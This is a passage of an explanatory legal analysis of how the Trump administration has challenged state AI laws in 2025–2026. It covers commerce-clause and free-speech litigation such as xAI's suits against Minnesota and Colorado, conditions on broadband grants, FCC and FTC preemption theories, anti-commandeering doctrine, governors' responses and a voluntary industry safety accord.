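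The commerce argument relies on the dormant Commerce Clause. Courts almost always strike down state laws that favor local businesses over out-of-state competitors, so they would probably strike down an AI law that exempted developers based in the state. California's SB 53 has no such exemption, and because so many AI companies are based there, the state's own businesses bear much of the cost.

A challenger could argue instead that California is in effect regulating the whole country. The Supreme Court made that argument much harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California voters had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, wherever the farm was. Most of the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so farmers elsewhere would have to change their barns or give up the California market. The pork producers, who did not claim that the law favored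 California farmers, asked the Court for a general rule against state laws that control business in other states, and all nine justices refused.

This weakens Trump's complaint about states that regulate beyond their borders. A developer that changes its model nationwide because of a California law is in much the same position as an Iowa farmer who changes how he raises pigs so that he can sell pork in California.

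The pork producers also relied on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which lets a court strike down even a law that treats everyone equally if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. They lost on this point too, but only by five votes to four, and six justices indicated that such claims remain possible. Bullock gives this part of *Ross* too little weight.

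Supporters of preemption, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, base their case on *Pike*, arguing that laws like New York's RAISE Act impose large costs on the country and are unlikely to make anyone safer. Bullock replies that legislators, not judges, should decide whether a safety law is worth its cost. He also notes that the Court in *Pike* distinguished safety laws from the rule it struck down, which concerned the packing of Arizona cantaloupes.

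Bullock probably has the stronger argument about the current frontier safety laws. Large developers already write and publish safety frameworks, so it would be difficult to prove that requiring them to do so is clearly excessive. A state that required its own version of a model, at great cost and for little benefit, would be much more vulnerable to a legal challenge.

The argument about existing federal regulations is weaker because there are few federal AI regulations for a state law to conflict with. Bullock adds that if an expensive state law did conflict with one, the affected companies could have sued without waiting for the Justice Department.

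### Free speech claims

Some state AI laws require companies to publish certain information, and others restrict what their models may produce. Both kinds of law can raise problems under the First Amendment, which protects companies' speech as well as individuals'. Trump told the Commerce Department to look for state laws that unconstitutionally force companies to disclose information.

Courts usually let governments require plain factual statements about a product, but they are more suspicious when a company must take a position on a disputed subject. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California ruled that the state probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A developer could argue that SB 53's safety frameworks are similar to those reports. The state would answer that describing how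 a company tests whether a model can help with biological weapons is more like describing a car's safety.

Minnesota's case concerns what a model may produce. The state banned AI "nudification", the creation of realistic nude images of people from clothed pictures of them, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the law took effect, arguing that the law restricts speech because of its content and is too broad. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Justice Department filed in support of xAI in August.

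The judge refused to block the law on September 4, and xAI appealed the same day. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* explains that he ruled mainly on the company's delay of nearly three months after the governor signed the law. He also found that the law would not cause xAI irreparable harm. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reported that he found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favored Minnesota. But he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win its free speech claim, so other states with similar bans have little guidance on whether theirs are constitutional.

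Keith Ellison, the attorney general defending the Minnesota law, also joined that month's letter asking Congress for federal rules. *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI development* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) attributes the letter to a bipartisan group of 26.

### The fight over Colorado's law

xAI had sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on April 9, 2026, over the state's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination. It made six constitutional claims, based on free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. xAI said the act would force developers to give up the search for objective truth and promote Colorado's views on subjects such as racial justice. It also objected that the act exempted discrimination meant to "increase diversity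 or redress historical discrimination".

The federal government joined the suit on xAI's side on April 24. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* called this the administration's first move in court to limit states' power over AI. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the government join an equal protection lawsuit if the attorney general certifies that it is of general public importance, as the acting attorney general had done. The Justice Department therefore did not have to prove a burden on commerce to join.

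The government argued that Colorado's attempt to prevent discrimination was itself discriminatory. The act required companies that used AI to screen tenants to watch for results that disadvantaged a protected group. A company that found a disparity would feel pressure to adjust the software to eliminate it. In the government's view, the state was therefore pushing companies to take race and other protected characteristics into account.

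The exemption for diversity supports this argument to some extent. But a company can often reduce a disparity without considering anyone's race, for example by dropping a question unrelated to whether a tenant pays rent. Bullock, who thinks the 2024 act was a bad law, also points out that it covered only "unlawful" differences in treatment or impact. It added a duty to guard against discrimination but did not obviously make new kinds of results illegal.

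No judge has ruled on these arguments. On April 27, a magistrate judge granted a request to put the case on hold, which the parties had made partly because legislators might change the act. Colorado replaced it seventeen days later. The hold also covers the replacement:

- xAI must ask for an injunction within 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules.
- Weiser cannot start an investigation or any other enforcement over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court decides that request.

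The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but this agreement will probably delay its enforcement. Colorado published draft rules on October 6, and Crenshaw expected the final rules only shortly before the law takes effect. If the state adopts them in late December, xAI will have until late January to file its request, and the court will then need time to decide. The judge's order does not limit the protection to xAI, so its literal wording covers every company's violations during that period.

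The administration has thus helped delay enforcement of a state AI law without winning a legal argument. The replacement law may be harder for it to challenge, because Colorado removed the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination that the government had objected to. But xAI can amend its complaint and could argue that the notices and explanations companies must still give people are compelled speech.

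### Withholding federal money

Bullock thinks the threat to federal grants is the part of Trump's order most likely to affect state AI laws. A state can keep enforcing a law during a lawsuit, but it may not want to risk hundreds of millions of dollars to keep it.

The clearest target is the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, which Congress created in 2021 with $42.45 billion to extend high-speed internet access. In June 2025, the Commerce Department withdrew its approval for states to spend the money on anything other than building networks. Bullock cites an estimate that this affects more than $21 billion. Trump told the department to make states with onerous AI laws ineligible for that money, as far as federal law allows.

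Congress may attach conditions to federal money, but the Supreme Court limits those conditions. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Court let Congress withhold 5 percent of certain highway funds from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. Under *Dole* and related cases, a state must have clear notice of the condition, and the condition must relate to the purpose of the money and must not coerce the state.

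The states can reasonably argue that they lacked notice, because the Commerce Department divided the broadband money among them in June 2023, two and a half years before Trump mentioned AI laws as a condition. The government could answer that the department has withdrawn its approval for this part of the money, so each state would know about the condition before accepting a new award.

They have a better argument about relevance. In *Dole*, the drinking age was clearly connected to highway safety, since young people were driving across state lines to drink. Trump claims in his order that inconsistent AI rules threaten broadband projects and the growth of AI applications that need fast networks. Bullock finds this hard to take seriously, and a duty to publish a safety framework seems unlikely to stop anyone from building broadband networks.

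Coercion is probably the states' weakest argument. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court stopped Congress from threatening to take away all of a state's existing Medicaid money, which made up more than a tenth of the average state's budget. If the $21 billion were divided equally among the 56 states and territories in the broadband program, each would get a single payment of $375 million, which most states could manage without, though losing it would hurt.

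A funding condition set by the president has an additional weakness because the Constitution gives Congress the power to spend, and an agency can add a condition only if Congress has allowed it to. The Transportation Department, for example, required states to help enforce immigration law in return for grants. In November 2025, a federal court in Rhode Island ruled that the department had exceeded its statutory authority, acted arbitrarily and violated the Constitution's limits on spending conditions.

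States would have a harder time suing over the broadband money. Congress exempted decisions about the program from the usual law on arbitrary agency action and told courts to overturn them only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. States could argue that these limits do not apply when the department goes beyond the statute altogether, but Bullock describes that exception as narrow. Even a state that won could wait years for its money.

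Trump also told every federal agency to consider similar conditions for its discretionary grants, which make up more than a quarter of the roughly $1 trillion that state and local governments receive each year. A state could qualify by not passing a conflicting AI law. A state that already had one would have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it during the grant period.

Many governors would lack the power to make that promise, because they normally cannot suspend a statute and may not control the attorney general who enforces it. The federal government might therefore need a state's attorney general or legislature to agree, and either could refuse.

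### What the FCC and FTC can claim

Trump asked the FCC to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Such a standard could displace much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act if the FCC had the authority to issue it. But the FCC's authority covers telecommunications, and courts have become less willing to let agencies find large new powers in old statutes. Bullock quotes Lawrence Spiwak, a strong supporter of preemption, who studied the question and called the idea "a Quixotic exercise in futility".

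The FTC has a better starting point, because its power to stop deceptive business practices already covers AI companies. Its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) appeared on July 7, almost four months late. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains the theory behind it:

1. AI companies lead people to expect that their systems will try to give accurate answers.
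2. A company that secretly steers its system toward another goal, such as an ideological one, deceives its users.
3. A state law that pushes a company to do this conflicts with the federal ban on deception.
4. Federal law therefore preempts the state law to the extent of that conflict.

The first two steps are plausible. If a company sold hiring software as neutral while secretly changing applicants' scores, employers would have good reason to feel misled. The commission also distinguishes deliberate steering from a model's ordinary mistakes.

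The third step is the weak one, because a company can comply with both laws by telling its users what it does. For example, a developer could adjust its hiring software to satisfy a state discrimination law and disclose the change prominently. Arnold & Porter note that one could reply that the state law is still an obstacle to federal policy, because such adjustments can be hard to explain fully. Even so, Bullock could find no case in which the commission had used its ban on deception to preempt a state civil rights or consumer protection law.

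Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported that the commission's proposal centered on Colorado rules that the state had already repealed. The proposal also discusses the replacement law, which the commission thinks could still make AI companies liable for discrimination by their customers.

The proposal also fits poorly with the administration's free speech arguments. The Justice Department opposes state laws that interfere with what AI models produce, while the FTC would investigate companies whose models produce answers it considers distorted. In a joint comment with allied organizations, the digital rights group EFF (2026) argued that this would violate the First Amendment by making the FTC a judge of which AI answers are accurate enough. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026) credited the FTC in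 *Public Comment re* with drawing attention to the free speech problems in state laws, but also examined how federal involvement in judging accuracy would affect expression.

The FTC voted 2-0 to ask for public comments on a proposed policy statement (FTC, 2026). Comments were due on July 31, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version. Even if adopted, the statement would not be a regulation and generally could not preempt state law by itself. A company could cite it in a lawsuit, but the judge would decide whether the state law actually conflicts with federal law.

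### What Washington cannot make a governor do

The Constitution does not let the federal government compel governors to carry out a national AI policy, though federal officials might prefer to have governors do it, since states have far more inspectors and local offices. The Supreme Court calls such compulsion "commandeering", and the rule against it binds Congress as well as the president.

In *New York v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not force states either to regulate radioactive waste as it instructed or to take ownership of it. *Printz v. United States* (1997) extended the rule to officials who carry out the law. Congress had told local police chiefs to run background checks on people buying handguns, and the Court struck down that command 5–4.

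If Congress set a national standard for hiring software, Trump could not order Governor Stein to have North Carolina's agencies inspect employers for compliance. He could use federal inspectors or offer North Carolina money to do the work. A state can still agree to help, which is one reason the limits on funding conditions matter.

The most relevant recent case is *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), which New Jersey won. Congress had barred states from authorizing sports betting, and the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot order a state legislature to pass a law or forbid it from passing one. Congress can still preempt state law, but only by regulating private people and companies or giving them rights. A federal AI law is therefore more likely to survive a court challenge if it sets requirements for developers, or protects them from state duties, than if it only forbids states from legislating.

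### Why most governors' orders are safe

Trump's order treats state governments' own use of AI differently from their regulation of companies. He told his advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress but not to propose preempting "State government procurement and use of AI". He also exempted child safety laws and most state rules on data center infrastructure.

These exclusions cover nearly everything governors did by order in 2025, including Mississippi's inventory, Louisiana's purchasing freeze, North Carolina's oversight teams and Virginia's DeepSeek ban. North Carolina's AI council therefore had good reason in January 2026 to see no conflict between its work and the presidential order. The data center orders that governors signed later in 2026 also mostly fall within the exclusion for infrastructure.

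But the exclusions apply only to the advice for Congress, not to the instructions on lawsuits, the Commerce Department's list or grants. The department could therefore try to list a purchasing rule such as California's proposed certification, under which vendors would explain how they limit harmful bias. The state would reply that a governor's instructions to his own purchasing officers are not a "State AI law" and, if that failed, could invoke the market participant doctrine.

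### How governors responded

In early December 2025, before Trump signed the order, Governor DeSantis, a Republican, wrote on social media that an executive order could not preempt state legislation, though Congress might be able to. He was right about the law, and he kept asking Florida's legislature for its own AI protections in 2026.

Democratic governors mostly continued making AI policy too. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after the presidential order. Newsom issued his purchasing order in March 2026 and presented it as a response to Trump's retreat from AI protections, then signed two more AI orders that year. Murphy had less than six weeks left in office when Trump signed the order, so responsibility for New Jersey's AI policy soon passed to Mikie Sherrill.

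Colorado changed course most clearly. The lawsuit and the presidential order may have hurried its legislators, but Governor Polis had wanted to revise the 2024 act since he signed it.

The administration may have had more influence on laws that never passed. Axios reported that the White House was contacting legislators in Republican states to change AI bills it disliked. Those states also have more reason to worry about losing grants, since many are rural and have small budgets, while California and New York can more easily do without the money. Fewer states passed AI laws in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, which is consistent with the threat having worked, but legislators could also have held back because of Colorado's trouble or because they expected Congress to act.

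### The accord of September 2026

By autumn 2026, the White House was also asking AI companies to accept some safeguards. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with Trump on September 29. The White House said on December 3 that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters.

The accord does not change state law. California can still fine a company that breaks its own safety framework, and Illinois can still require audits from 2028.

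A voluntary commitment to audits could still affect what states do. If the audits are thorough and the companies publish the results, state legislators may see less need to require their own. If a company used its promise to reassure customers and then broke it, a state attorney general might sue under the state's law against deceptive business practices. Such lawsuits would let states partly enforce the commitment, even though the administration has tried to restrain them.

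The executive order that Trump signed the same day tells federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" but does not change the legal definition, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. States such as Mississippi that took their definition from federal statute can therefore keep using it.

In November, the Justice Department created a second AI task force to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026). The new task force is also the department's main link to the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's AI task force. Because its announced purpose is to enforce the law against people who misuse AI, states may find it easier to work with than the department's earlier task force, which was created to sue them.
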